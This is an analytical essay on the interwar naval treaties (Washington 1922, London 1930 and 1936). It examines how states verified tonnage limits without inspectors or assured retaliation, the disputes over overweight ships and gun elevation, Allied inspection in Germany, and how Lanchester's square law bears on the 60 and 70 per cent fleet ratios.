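# Interwar naval arms limitation as arms control without assured retaliation

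## The naval treaties and the role of assured retaliation in arms control

Between 1922 and 1939, treaties limited the total tonnage of the main navies, the size of individual ships and the size of their guns. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the founding treaty at Washington in 1922. Germany, already under strict naval limits from the peace settlement of 1919, joined the system in 1935 through a separate agreement with Britain. The Washington treaty gave its parties no right to inspect one another's dockyards, and Japan, Italy and Germany all built ships heavier than they declared.

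The interwar naval treaties interest students of arms control because their signatories lacked assured retaliation, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a full first strike. Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons rested on that ability. A government that has it can tolerate a fair amount of cheating, since a few hidden missiles will not save the cheater from retaliation. Between the wars, a rival that gained enough at sea might win a war outright and leave the loser with little to retaliate with. The amount of cheating an agreement could survive under those conditions depended on each state's verification tolerance, meaning the largest undetected or unanswered violation it could accept without endangering its security.

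### The treaties and their parties

The naval treaties began as a way out of a race to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that naval officers then expected to decide wars at sea. By 1921 the United States had plans that would have given it fifty modern battleships, Japan had authorised eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain intended to start eight very large ships of its own. Congress no longer wanted to fund the American programme, and Britain could hardly afford its own. When the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed at the Washington conference in November 1921 that everyone stop building and start scrapping ships, the delegates accepted most of his plan for capital ships.

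The main dates run as follows.

- June 1919: the Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany to six old battleships, forbade it submarines and capped any replacement armoured ship at 10,000 tons.
- February 1922: the five powers signed the Washington treaty, which took effect in August 1923. It capped capital ships and aircraft carriers both singly and in total, and cruisers only singly.
- 1927: a conference at Geneva tried to limit total cruiser tonnage and failed, because, as Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* recounts, Britain and the United States could not agree on the figures.
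- April 1930: the five powers signed a further treaty in London. Only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted its Part III, which limited total tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines.
- December 1934: Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty.
- June 1935: the Anglo-German Naval Agreement allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British Commonwealth tonnage. Britain thereby set aside the naval clauses of Versailles without French consent.
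- March 1936: the United States, France and members of the British Commonwealth signed a second London treaty, which kept the caps on single ships and gave up the caps on total tonnage. Japan had walked out of the conference and Italy declined to sign.
- 1939: Hitler denounced the Anglo-German agreement in April, and the war that began in September ended what was left. The 1936 treaty still had three years to run, since its Article 27, in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, set an expiry date of 31 December 1942.

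The expiry dates matter because a ship that violated the treaties one year could be legal the next. Article XXIII of the Washington treaty (published by the State Department in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*) kept the agreement in force until at least the end of 1936 and allowed any one party to end it for all five with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, just in time for the earliest possible exit. The tonnage limits of the 1930 treaty also expired at the end of 1936, so from 1 January 1937 Japan was under no naval treaty limit. Japan therefore broke no agreement when it laid down the battleship *Yamato* that November at nearly twice the old maximum size, although the overweight cruisers it had completed earlier were violations.

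Italy remained under the Washington limits until the end of 1936, so the overweight battleships it laid down in October 1934 breached them. It signed the 1930 treaty but stayed out of Part III, and neither Italy nor France deposited a ratification in October 1930 when the other signatories did. After the Washington limits expired, Italy was under no limit for two years, until it adhered to the 1936 treaty in December 1938.

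Germany never joined the Washington treaty, so until 1935 the far lower limits of Versailles applied to it. The 1935 agreement with Britain set a ratio for total tonnage. Germany formally accepted the 35,000-ton cap on single battleships only in a further agreement with Britain in July 1937, a year after German yards had laid down the *Bismarck*. This makes it hard to say whether the *Bismarck*'s excess weight violated a treaty, and if so, which one.

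A state breached a naval treaty if it built beyond the limits while still bound by them. It could lawfully build beyond them after giving notice and withdrawing, even if this alarmed its neighbours. A navy could also gain an advantage in something no treaty limited, such as better torpedoes, without committing a breach. Later writers often fail to distinguish these cases, so their estimates of how much cheating occurred vary with which ones they count.

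### The main limits

The treaties set quantitative limits, which capped the number of ships or total tonnage a state could have in a class, and qualitative limits, which capped the characteristics of individual ships. They measured ships by standard displacement, which is roughly a ship's weight in long tons when ready for sea but without its fuel. The table lists the Washington figures alongside the totals that the 1930 London treaty added for the three powers that accepted them.

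| Class, and year of the total | Largest single ship and gun | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 35,000 tons, 16-inch | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ratio of those totals | | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 27,000 tons (two ships of up to 33,000 allowed), 8-inch | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
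| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, 1930 | 10,000 tons, 8-inch | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no total | no total |
| Cruisers with smaller guns, 1930 | 10,000 tons, 6.1-inch | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no total | no total |
| Destroyers, 1930 | 1,850 tons, 5.1-inch | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no total | no total |
| Submarines, 1930 | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch (three larger boats allowed) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no total | no total |

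The Washington figures come from the official British printing, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), and the 1930 figures from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Secondary accounts disagree, so the treaty texts are worth checking. Many accounts give the capital ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, which does not follow from the treaty's totals. It does follow if the American and British totals are rounded to 500,000 tons and the Japanese total to 300,000 while France and Italy stay at 175,000, as in Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

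The ceilings in Article IV can also cause confusion because they applied to replacement tonnage, the fleet each power would have once it had replaced its old ships. The fleets the powers kept in the meantime were different. The British list totaled 558,950 tons even after the planned scrapping, the Japanese 301,320, and the French about 221,000 metric tons, well above France's eventual ceiling.

For most of the period, almost no country could legally start a new capital ship. The Washington treaty stopped construction for ten years from November 1921, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. The 1930 treaty extended the stop to the end of 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy. Competition moved to 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, soon called "treaty cruisers". The 1936 treaty kept the 35,000-ton cap on battleships. It lowered the gun limit to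 14 inches on condition that the other Washington powers agreed, but Japan refused and the limit went back to 16. The treaty also capped new carriers at 23,000 tons, according to the National Library of New Zealand copy.

The negotiators fought over margins that look small beside these totals. Japanese naval planners held that they needed a fleet at least 70 per cent the size of the American one to win a war, and the Washington treaty gave them 60 per cent. The difference was 52,500 tons of capital ships, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size. Japan did better in the smaller classes in 1930, when its limits in the four categories added up to 367,050 tons against 526,200 for the United States, just under 70 per cent. A dispute over one ship nearly held up the Washington conference. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes how Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship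 *Mutsu*. In exchange, the United States could finish two battleships already more than 90 per cent complete, and Britain could build two new ones. If the planners were right about the value of such margins, they could safely overlook very little. It is far from certain that they were right, since a staff's belief about ratios is poor evidence of what would happen in battle.

### Assured retaliation and small violations

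Unlike interwar naval limitation, nuclear arms control began with assured retaliation in place. A US Department of Defense history of the period traces the Nixon administration's decision to enter the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to the arrival of strategic parity. Parity here means that each superpower had enough weapons that those surviving a devastating first strike could do unacceptable damage in return.

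Assured retaliation loosens the demands on verification by reducing what a state can gain from cheating. If a state keeps some of its missiles on submarines that its rival cannot find, the rival might cheat by hiding fifty extra missiles on land. Those missiles could hit more cities and airfields but not the submarines, so the rival would still face about the same retaliation if it attacked. A violation begins to matter when it weakens the victim's ability to retaliate. Extra accurate warheads could do that if most of the victim's missiles sat in fixed silos, as could a working defence against the missiles that survived a first strike.

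Actual Soviet violations mostly fell short of this. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* reviews the cases the US government listed in 1993. A radar at Krasnoyarsk plainly broke the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences, but Hafemeister judges that it could not have helped much in shooting down American missiles. The listed violations of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, were matters of sloppiness and procedural disputes. In one, inspectors found two missiles at a base that should already have sent them away. In another, Soviet officials refused for ten days to let an American scanner x-ray missiles leaving a factory.

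A more serious suspicion concerned 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union had meanwhile destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. Hafemeister had worked for the Senate committee that demanded the 1993 report and wrote as a defender of the treaties, so the verdict is not neutral. But the committee's method was good. It modelled a nuclear exchange with and without the violations and compared the surviving forces.

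Even with a secure deterrent, American officials still compared totals, much as admirals had in 1922. The Nixon administration also had criteria for how much nuclear force was sufficient, which Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, valued as guidelines for SALT. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, one of them was that the Soviet Union should not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would itself suffer. Because this criterion compared the two sides' losses, every extra missile mattered.

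### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials turned this reasoning into a test for treaties. Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that in the SALT years they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and cancel out the danger. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the likely outcome of a war or crisis when nobody responds in time. The CIA's *SALT II* paper on verification instead emphasized the cheater's calculation, saying that the chances of timely discovery had to be "high enough to deter a significant violation".

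The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained nothing militarily, and that letting such breaches pass would hurt the United States politically. They adopted the term "effective verification", but the definition that Paul Nitze, the veteran arms negotiator, gave the Senate during the INF hearings in 1988 kept the core of the earlier standard. As Hafemeister quotes it, the United States had to detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The CIA deputy director's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* described the purpose of INF verification in nearly the same terms. Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition in 1992 and added that monitoring should detect patterns of marginal violations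 that posed no immediate risk. Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike in ratification hearings.

Both standards allow some violations to go undetected. Each depends on how large a violation must be to matter and how long the victim needs to respond. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, posed the first question in terms that apply to any treaty: "what scale of evasion would be militarily significant?" The answer depends as much on the forces involved as on the quality of the monitoring, so it can change while the treaty text stays the same. Woolf's example is the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited strategic warheads and had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's. It would therefore have no reason to build more warheads if Russia kept more than it had promised, and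 could tolerate a violation of almost any size.

Detecting a violation also achieves little if the victim cannot or will not act on it. Woolf reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union because they expected it to cheat and the United States to notice but not respond.

### Why a battle fleet was different

The main task of a battle fleet was to destroy the opposing battle fleet. Blockading a coast, landing an army and protecting merchant ships all depended on winning that battle or deterring the enemy from fighting it. A country that built more battleships than a treaty allowed therefore directly threatened the ships its opponent would have used to retaliate, whereas adding land-based missiles does not make an opponent's hidden submarines any less safe.

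A single lost battle could also decide a war. At Tsushima in May 1905, Russia lost every battleship it had brought, while Japan lost three torpedo boats. Russia had no second fleet to send, and it made peace that September. Winston Churchill later wrote that Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet in 1916, could have lost the war in an afternoon. No Cold War submarine commander was in that position.

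Without assured retaliation, the clause "in time to respond" also becomes much harder to meet. A nuclear power has most of its response ready before anyone cheats, but the obvious response for a naval power was to build, and a battleship took about four years. Britain laid down *King George V* in January 1937 and completed it in December 1940. The cheater needs years too, so a victim that discovers the violation when the rival lays the keel can finish its own ship not long after, provided it has a free slipway, armour plate and money. If it finds out only when the rival's ship joins the fleet, it faces years of inferiority. Hidden weight in a declared ship is especially hard to answer in time, because everyone knows that the ship exists but the extra armour or engine power may come to light only in battle.

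The contrast has limits. A weaker fleet could refuse battle and stay in harbour, as the German fleet mostly did after 1916, and still tie down the ships watching it. Submarines could keep sinking merchant ships after the surface fleet could no longer fight, and were perhaps the period's closest equivalent to a surviving force that could hurt the victor. Britain tried and failed to have them abolished at the Washington Conference.

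Distance also gave some protection. In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific. That left American and British possessions near Japan exposed, but also made it harder for either side to fight a decisive battle in the other's home waters. A small Japanese gain in tonnage was therefore less dangerous to California than to the Philippines.

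States could also retaliate by building more ships. Neither the Washington treaty nor the London treaty of 1930 set a penalty for violations, but Article 21 of the London treaty dealt with building by outsiders such as France and Italy. A party to Part III that felt threatened could notify the others and raise its own tonnage, and they could then raise theirs in proportion. The threat of competitive building had already influenced Japan at Washington, where Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, accepted the 60 per cent ratio over the protests of his own naval adviser because he expected Japan to lose an unrestricted race against American industry. But ships took a long time to build, so the threat could deter a government that was planning for the next ten years, but much less reliably one that expected to win within two.

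## What the treaty texts counted, and what they let others check

The Washington negotiators limited warships mainly by weight, which rivals could not see and had no right to measure. Rivals could count a ship's guns and estimate its length from a photograph, but for its weight they relied on the owner's declaration, checked against whatever their own intelligence officers could find out.

### Standard displacement

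A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so navies give a ship's weight as its displacement. That figure changes daily as the ship burns oil and uses up stores, and in 1921 each navy had its own convention about what load to include. Fuel was the most awkward item because American ships had to cross the Pacific and carried far more of it than Italian ships, which worked in the Mediterranean. Under a limit that included fuel, every extra ton of oil would have meant a ton less armour or guns for the Americans, so negotiators left fuel out. According to Naval Gazing, an American ship would still have been weaker than an otherwise equal Italian one, because it needed a bigger hull to hold the oil, but by much less than if fuel had counted.

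The definition of standard displacement in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) covers a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". It includes ammunition, provisions, drinking water and all the stores the ship would carry in war, but excludes fuel and reserve feed water, the spare water for the boilers. Because no ship went to sea fully loaded but without fuel, standard displacement was always a calculated figure. Builders either added up the weights of the parts or measured how deep the finished ship floated and subtracted the excluded weights.

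The wording left some room for choice because it covered the ammunition a ship was "intended" to carry in war, and the ship's owner decided how many shells that was. Ships already complete in 1922 kept their old national ratings, so the treaty's totals combined figures that navies had calculated by different methods.

The thresholds between classes also mattered. The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, above 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches. Read literally, this made a 10,500-ton cruiser an illegal capital ship, though governments do not seem to have pressed the point. A carrier of 10,000 tons or less did not count as a carrier. Japan began the small carrier *Ryūjō* in 1929 to exploit this gap, and Article 3 of the 1930 London treaty closed it by counting carriers of any size. But Article 8 of the same treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons,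 and Japan then tried to fit much of a destroyer's armament onto ships of about that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

Outsiders could not work out a ship's weight by looking at it, because the weight depended partly on the curves of the hull below the waterline. Britain gave the dimensions of its new battleship *Nelson* as 702 feet long at the waterline, 106 feet wide and 30 feet deep below the water at 35,000 tons. A ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet, so a box of that size would displace about 63,800 tons, and the underwater hull filled about 55 per cent of it. An observer who knew all three dimensions exactly but guessed 58 per cent would be wrong by nearly 2,000 tons.

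An observer on the quay could learn little from how deep a ship floated, because a full load of fuel could lower it as much as illegal armour would. If *Nelson*'s hull at the waterline filled about 70 per cent of the rectangle around it, each extra foot of depth meant roughly 1,500 tons. Exceeding the limit by 10 per cent would lower the ship by a little over two feet, but it could also carry nearly 4,000 tons of oil, which would lower it by more than that.

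Even an accurate weight was only a rough guide to fighting strength. After the Geneva conference of 1927 broke down over cruisers, the Hoover administration looked in 1929 for a "yardstick" for comparing unlike navies. None was forthcoming, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, and the 1930 treaty continued to use tonnage.

### What governments had to report

The three main treaties required governments to tell one another progressively more about their new ships.

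| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships covered | Capital ships and carriers | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | All of these |
| First report | "Promptly", with dates of authorisation and keel-laying | Within a month after keel-laying | Annual programme, then details at least four months before keel-laying |
| Report on completion | "Promptly" | Within a month | Within a month |
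| Size | Standard displacement, length, beam and draught | The same | The same |
| Guns | Nothing | Calibre of the largest | Number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches and above |
| Engines | Nothing | Nothing | Horsepower, speed, type of machinery and fuel |
| Armour | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Right to inspect | None | None | None |

Under the Washington rules, a government that wanted to replace an old capital ship or carrier first had to name it. It then had to report when it had authorised the replacement, when it laid the keel, and the new ship's planned displacement and principal dimensions. On completion it had to report the displacement and dimensions again. The treaty capped the calibre of guns but did not require governments to report it.

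The treaty did not require parties to report cruisers they built for themselves, although the powers were about to build these ships in large numbers. Article XVI did require a report when a party's shipyard built a warship for a country outside the treaty, so Britain would have had to announce a cruiser it built for a South American navy.

Article 10 of the 1930 treaty filled most of this gap, as the text at NavWeaps shows. The duty bound each of the five powers only once it had ratified, so it did not at first bind Italy, which was building some of the ships in question.

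The 1936 treaty made the largest change by requiring reports before construction. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, each party had to circulate its building programme in the first four months of the year, listing the number of ships in each category and the calibre of their largest guns. It then had to send details of each ship, and could not lay the keel until four months after all the other parties had received both documents. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, the four months started again. It could not lay down any ship missing from its programmes. Each January it also had to report important alterations to existing ships.

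This gave rivals about five months' more warning than the 1930 rules, a modest but useful gain given how long a battleship took to build. It also let their naval architects check whether the figures were consistent. A hull of a given size needs a certain horsepower to reach a given speed, so a false weight might make the stated horsepower implausible. A careful cheat could still understate the draught, the hardest dimension to check from outside, and keep the other figures roughly true. Recipients also had to keep the information confidential until the supplier published it, so journalists and independent naval writers could not examine it before then.

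Japan was not a party to the 1936 treaty, so the fullest reporting rules of the period did not apply to the navy that worried the Americans most. Britain had more success with Germany, since their 1935 agreement also provided for a continuing exchange of information. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of the period's arms agreements, attributes British interest in the agreement partly to the Admiralty's wish for concrete information about German construction.

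### Why the treaties had no inspectors

The same study examined the naval negotiations and "failed to reveal that such agencies were even considered". On this evidence, nobody proposed inspection at the naval talks. The governments had already argued about it in 1919, when France and its eastern European allies wanted international supervision of disarmament and Britain and the United States preferred to leave each nation responsible for its own compliance. France had enough influence at Versailles to get inspectors sent to Germany, but it had much less at the naval conferences, where Britain and the United States would have had to admit inspectors to their own dockyards.

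The powers probably also thought they could do without inspections. The most urgent task in 1922 was to destroy existing battleships, which was hard to fake because a visitor to the harbour could see whether a ship still had turrets. The Washington treaty required the owner to remove or destroy the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the range-finders, and either the side armour and conning tower or all the main engines. For ships going straight to scrap, this had to happen within six months of the treaty taking effect, and the owner then had another year to finish scrapping the ship.

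For the rest, navies planned to use their attachés, the officers they posted to embassies abroad. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found in a study that these officers rarely complained of having too little information to judge compliance. The exception was the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate. Japan let in no naval observers and only a few civilians, and American officers who had once scorned inspection gradually came to want it. The study treats fortification there as a breach of Article XIX of the Washington treaty, but that article does not name these islands. The mandate itself prohibited fortification more clearly. According to the study, Japanese records did not support the suspicions of fortification.

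The study's claim that supervision made no difference to compliance is harder to accept. It notes that Versailles had elaborate inspection and many violations, while the naval treaties had no inspection and seemed to have few violations. It attributes the difference to consent, since the Allies had imposed Versailles on Germany and the naval powers had negotiated their treaties. Consent surely mattered, but inspectors find violations that nobody would otherwise record, so compliance with a treaty that lacks them looks better than it is. The study concluded that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories" and that the evidence did not support charges of overweight German ships. Measurements of the ships have since made that conclusion untenable.

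The treaties also lacked any body to hear complaints. By traditional practice, a proven breach released the other parties from their obligations, which was a drastic remedy for an excess of a few hundred tons. As a less drastic step, a government could call a conference under Article XXI of the Washington treaty if changed circumstances affected its security. The 1936 treaty added an escalator clause for excessive building by countries outside the treaty.

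### Allowances and disputed readings

Some ships exceeded the main limits under rules that allowed this, or arguably allowed it. The Washington treaty let each power add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship or carrier to protect it against aircraft and submarines. The weight could go into thicker decks or into bulges, hollow structures along the hull that absorb the force of a torpedo. A power could not change the side armour or the calibre, number or "general type of mounting" of the main guns, except on certain French, Italian and British ships.

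The United States stretched this allowance when it built the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* from battlecruisers that it would otherwise have scrapped. Article IX allowed it to turn two such hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, 6,000 tons above the normal maximum. The US Navy listed each ship at 33,000 tons, with a note that this left out a further 3,000 tons for defence against air and submarine attack. Supporters of the American reading could argue that the hulls already existed and that the extra weight went into the kinds of protection the rule described. But the rule covered "retained" ships that a navy was reconstructing, while these two were unfinished and had their own ceiling in Article IX. The view that the allowance did not apply to them fits the text better. If so, each ship was 9 per cent over the limit, an excess as large as some that other navies concealed.

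Britain found its own gap in the definition of standard displacement. *Nelson* and its sister ship *Rodney* had compartments that could hold water to help protect against torpedoes, and the Admiralty did not count this water. The definition includes fresh water for the crew and excludes reserve feed water, but does not mention water inside the hull's protective spaces. A critic could fairly call leaving it out an evasion, since the water gave some of the protection that armour would have given, and armour did count. The 1930 negotiators explicitly excluded ballast water from the displacement of submarines, but did not change the wording for surface ships.

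A longer dispute was over how far battleships could raise their guns. Raising a gun increases its range, up to about 45 degrees, and American officers feared that British ships outranged theirs. *Gun Elevations*, a cable report of June 1923, describes a disagreement between the Navy Department, which wanted to alter thirteen ships, and the State Department. The State Department did not think the treaty forbade the alterations, but Hughes, the secretary of state, expected other countries to follow, which he thought would damage the spirit of the agreement.

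Edwin Denby, the navy secretary, had told Congress that Britain was already increasing the elevation of its guns. Britain answered that it had not altered the elevation on any capital ship since first putting the ship into service, and the State Department published a correction. According to the New Zealand Times' *United States Navy* (1923), this was enough to defeat the first proposal to elevate the American guns, but by December 1923 the Americans were again planning to spend over six million dollars on the work. Without inspectors, a government could nearly start a round of competitive building over a violation that had not happened, and the rival it accused could offer little except its word in reply.

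Britain held that the American plan would itself break the treaty. Its ambassador raised the matter in March 1923, but in May a minister told an MP that the government was not considering any diplomatic representations, according to Hansard (1923), the record of debates in the British Parliament. By July 1924 Britain was formally objecting to the plan, according to another cable report, *Naval Armaments*.

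Both sides could cite the same paragraph. Its first sentence bars any reconstruction except for defence against air and submarine attack, which plainly does not cover extending the range of the guns. A later sentence lists the forbidden changes to the main guns but does not mention elevation. Increasing the elevation might require a larger opening in the turret, but arguably did not change the "general type of mounting". Japan agreed with the American interpretation. According to *Divergent Opinion*, Hughes told Congress in January 1925 that the change would be legal but might revive naval competition.

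The next day President Coolidge came out against the change, whether or not the treaty allowed it. In *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, Coolidge (1925) argued that arms limitation depended more on public support for the policy than on a technical reading of the text. But the United States did raise the guns of the *Nevada* and *Oklahoma* when it rebuilt them in the late 1920s, and Britain did the same when it rebuilt the *Warspite* in the mid-1930s, while the Washington treaty was still in force.

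These cases differ from plain cheating mostly in their openness. The American carriers had a published note, and Congress debated the guns in public, so other governments could object or claim the same right. They could not do so when a builder left weight out of a declaration.

### The inspectors in Germany

Germany shows what inspection could do, because the Allies imposed it there. The Treaty of Versailles set up a Naval Inter-Allied Commission of Control with powers that no negotiator at Washington sought. According to the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, its members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. They supervised the breaking-up of unfinished ships in the yards and took delivery of the ships Germany had to surrender. They could also demand warship designs and details of guns and torpedoes. With the designs, they could have calculated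 a ship's weight before it was afloat.

The work began in January 1920. The Wanganui Herald's *The Peace Treaty* (1920) reported that a naval mission under Admiral Charlton visited the fortified island of Heligoland and then the base at Wilhelmshaven, where it found eight battleships in deplorable condition and crews singing patriotic songs. That same week the Taranaki Daily News (1920) reported that the commission had caught Germans building 995-ton ships to avoid a rule about handing over ships of more than 1,000 tons. These were probably merchant ships, since the treaty's threshold for taking merchant vessels as reparations was 1,000 tons.

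The visible part of naval disarmament went quickly. By the spring of 1920 Germany had surrendered four battleships, four light cruisers, 26 destroyers and all its submarines, according to Hansard's *Naval Material Surrender*, and two more battleships were due in May. In 1924 the British government called the work "practically complete" in Hansard's *Naval Disarmament* and wanted to withdraw the commission, which dissolved on 30 September. Germany had paid 3.8 million gold marks for the commission's upkeep, which was under a million dollars at the time and a small fraction of the price of one battleship.

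The commission missed some German military preparations or arrived too late to stop them. The German navy added new batteries and modern guns to its North Sea fortifications between the signing of the treaty and its entry into force. On the Baltic coast it salvaged 185 movable guns and mortars for the army. In 1922 German shipbuilders set up a design office in The Hague to preserve their knowledge of submarines. The commission could go to "any point whatever in German territory", but this right did not extend to the Netherlands.

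The inspectors also could not compel Germany to correct the violations they found. They complained first to the German government and then to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of Allied diplomats in Paris. If that failed too, the ambassadors could recommend that the Allies occupy more of Germany. In its study, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that Britain in particular often thought this penalty too severe for the offence, so the Allies increasingly let violations pass. The agency also judged that the control commissions and military attachés had measured German violations with remarkable accuracy.

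The naval commission was there to supervise destruction and left before Germany began to build large warships again, which limited it more than its powers did. When Germany laid down the *Deutschland* in 1929, under a Versailles limit of 10,000 tons, no Allied inspector had a standing right to enter the yard or ask for the drawings. The Council of the League of Nations could still have ordered an investigation by majority vote under Article 213 of the treaty, but it never did.

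## Combat models: how large a violation would have to be to matter

Without inspectors, a navy had to accept that some rival ships might weigh more than their owners declared. How much this mattered depended on how the extra weight would affect a battle, and naval officers had been trying to calculate such effects since at least 1902. Their models are crude, but they help explain why the same overweight ship could matter very little in one situation and a great deal in another.

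### The square law

In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer F. W. Lanchester (1916) compared fighting with swords to fighting with guns. He described men in hand-to-hand combat as each facing about one opponent, while any extra men on the larger side wait their turn. With guns, the whole larger force can fire at the smaller one from the start. The smaller force loses men faster, so its fire weakens faster, and the imbalance grows.

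To put this into equations for two fleets, let A and B be the number of ships each side still has in action. Let a be the rate at which one ship of the first fleet puts enemy ships out of action, and b the same rate for one ship of the second. Each fleet then shrinks in proportion to the number of enemy ships firing at it:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiply the top equation by aA and the bottom one by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so aA·dA/dt equals bB·dB/dt at every moment of the battle. It follows that

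aA² − bB² = constant.

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, and only the second fleet can fall to zero. A fleet's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its ships times the square of their number, which is the square law. In an example from *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay 2006), a force with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective, because doubling the number of units quadruples the force's strength.

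J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, had already derived the law at the Naval War College in 1902, in a paper the navy kept secret until 1972. Hughes (1992) reports in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* that Chase treated a ship's effectiveness as the product of its fighting power (the hits it delivers) and its staying power (the hits it can take before it is out of action). Ships that are twice as good as their opponents in both respects are therefore four times as effective, which is just enough to make up for being half as numerous.

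The derivation assumes that every ship can fire at every enemy ship, that gunners switch to a new target as soon as the old one is out of action, and that all the ships on a side are alike. It also assumes that each ship's effectiveness stays constant and that both sides fight to the finish. Lanchester thought naval battles came close to meeting these conditions. Ships cannot dig trenches, gunners aim each shell at a particular ship, and a whole fleet could concentrate its fire at a range of four or five miles.

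The law has a poor record on land. MacKay reports that it fits data from the tank battle of Kursk badly, perhaps partly because well-recorded battles tend to consist of many small engagements. Hughes argues that land battles break the law's assumptions in ways that sea battles do not, since defenders on land use terrain and much gunfire serves to pin the enemy down. In a thesis that Hughes summarises, Thomas Beall tested the gunnery and salvo equations on fourteen naval battles of the two world wars, and the equations reproduced the battles fairly well. But Beall had to put in what actually happened, such as which ships opened fire, when, and how often they hit. No planner in 1922 had that information about a future war, so the law is better for comparing situations than for predicting results.

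### Sixty or seventy per cent

Under the square law, the gap between the 70 per cent that Japanese planners wanted and the 60 per cent they got looks larger. A fleet with 70 per cent as many ships as the American fleet has 49 per cent of its fighting strength, and a fleet with 60 per cent as many has 36 per cent. The fleet of 70 is thus 36 per cent stronger than the fleet of 60. If each fought to the last ship against 100 American ships of equal quality, the fleet of 60 would sink 20 and the fleet of 70 would sink 29.

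Still, 49 is less than half of 100, so the law by itself gives Japan no reason to expect victory at 70 per cent. The planners had reached their figure by a simpler rule. Zimm explains in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* that they assumed an approaching fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defender's. At 10 to 7 the American fleet would be 43 per cent larger, a little below that threshold, and at 10 to 6 it would be 67 per cent larger, well above it. The threshold is equivalent to a ratio of 3 to 2. In September 1921 a Tokyo press report in Papers Past's *Naval Ratio* cited a "well informed quarter" that thought Japan should be content with that ratio.

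American planners had a similar rule. They assumed that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, because of poor maintenance, fouled hulls, low morale and attacks on the way. A fleet fighting 3,000 miles away in the western Pacific would therefore lose 30 per cent. An American fleet of ten would then count as seven, equal to a Japanese fleet of seven and about 17 per cent stronger than a fleet of six. The planners thought even that lead barely adequate.

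Zimm notes that the rule was unclear about how to apply the 30 per cent. This matters under the square law, because losing 30 per cent of its ships weakens a fleet much more than having every ship fight 30 per cent less well.

| American fighting strength divided by Japanese | Japan at 60 per cent | Japan at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No loss on the voyage | 2.78 | 2.04 |
| Each American ship 30 per cent less effective | 1.94 | 1.43 |
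| 30 per cent fewer American ships | 1.36 | 1.00 |

Japan reaches equality only at 70 per cent, and only if the voyage removes American ships from the battle altogether. The Japanese navy planned to remove them through a strategy of "ambush and decrease", in which submarines and light forces would attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before the battleships met. But in its own war games the navy never found the American fleet precisely and quickly enough to concentrate those attacks. It also meant to train harder than the Americans and to build ships that were better ton for ton.

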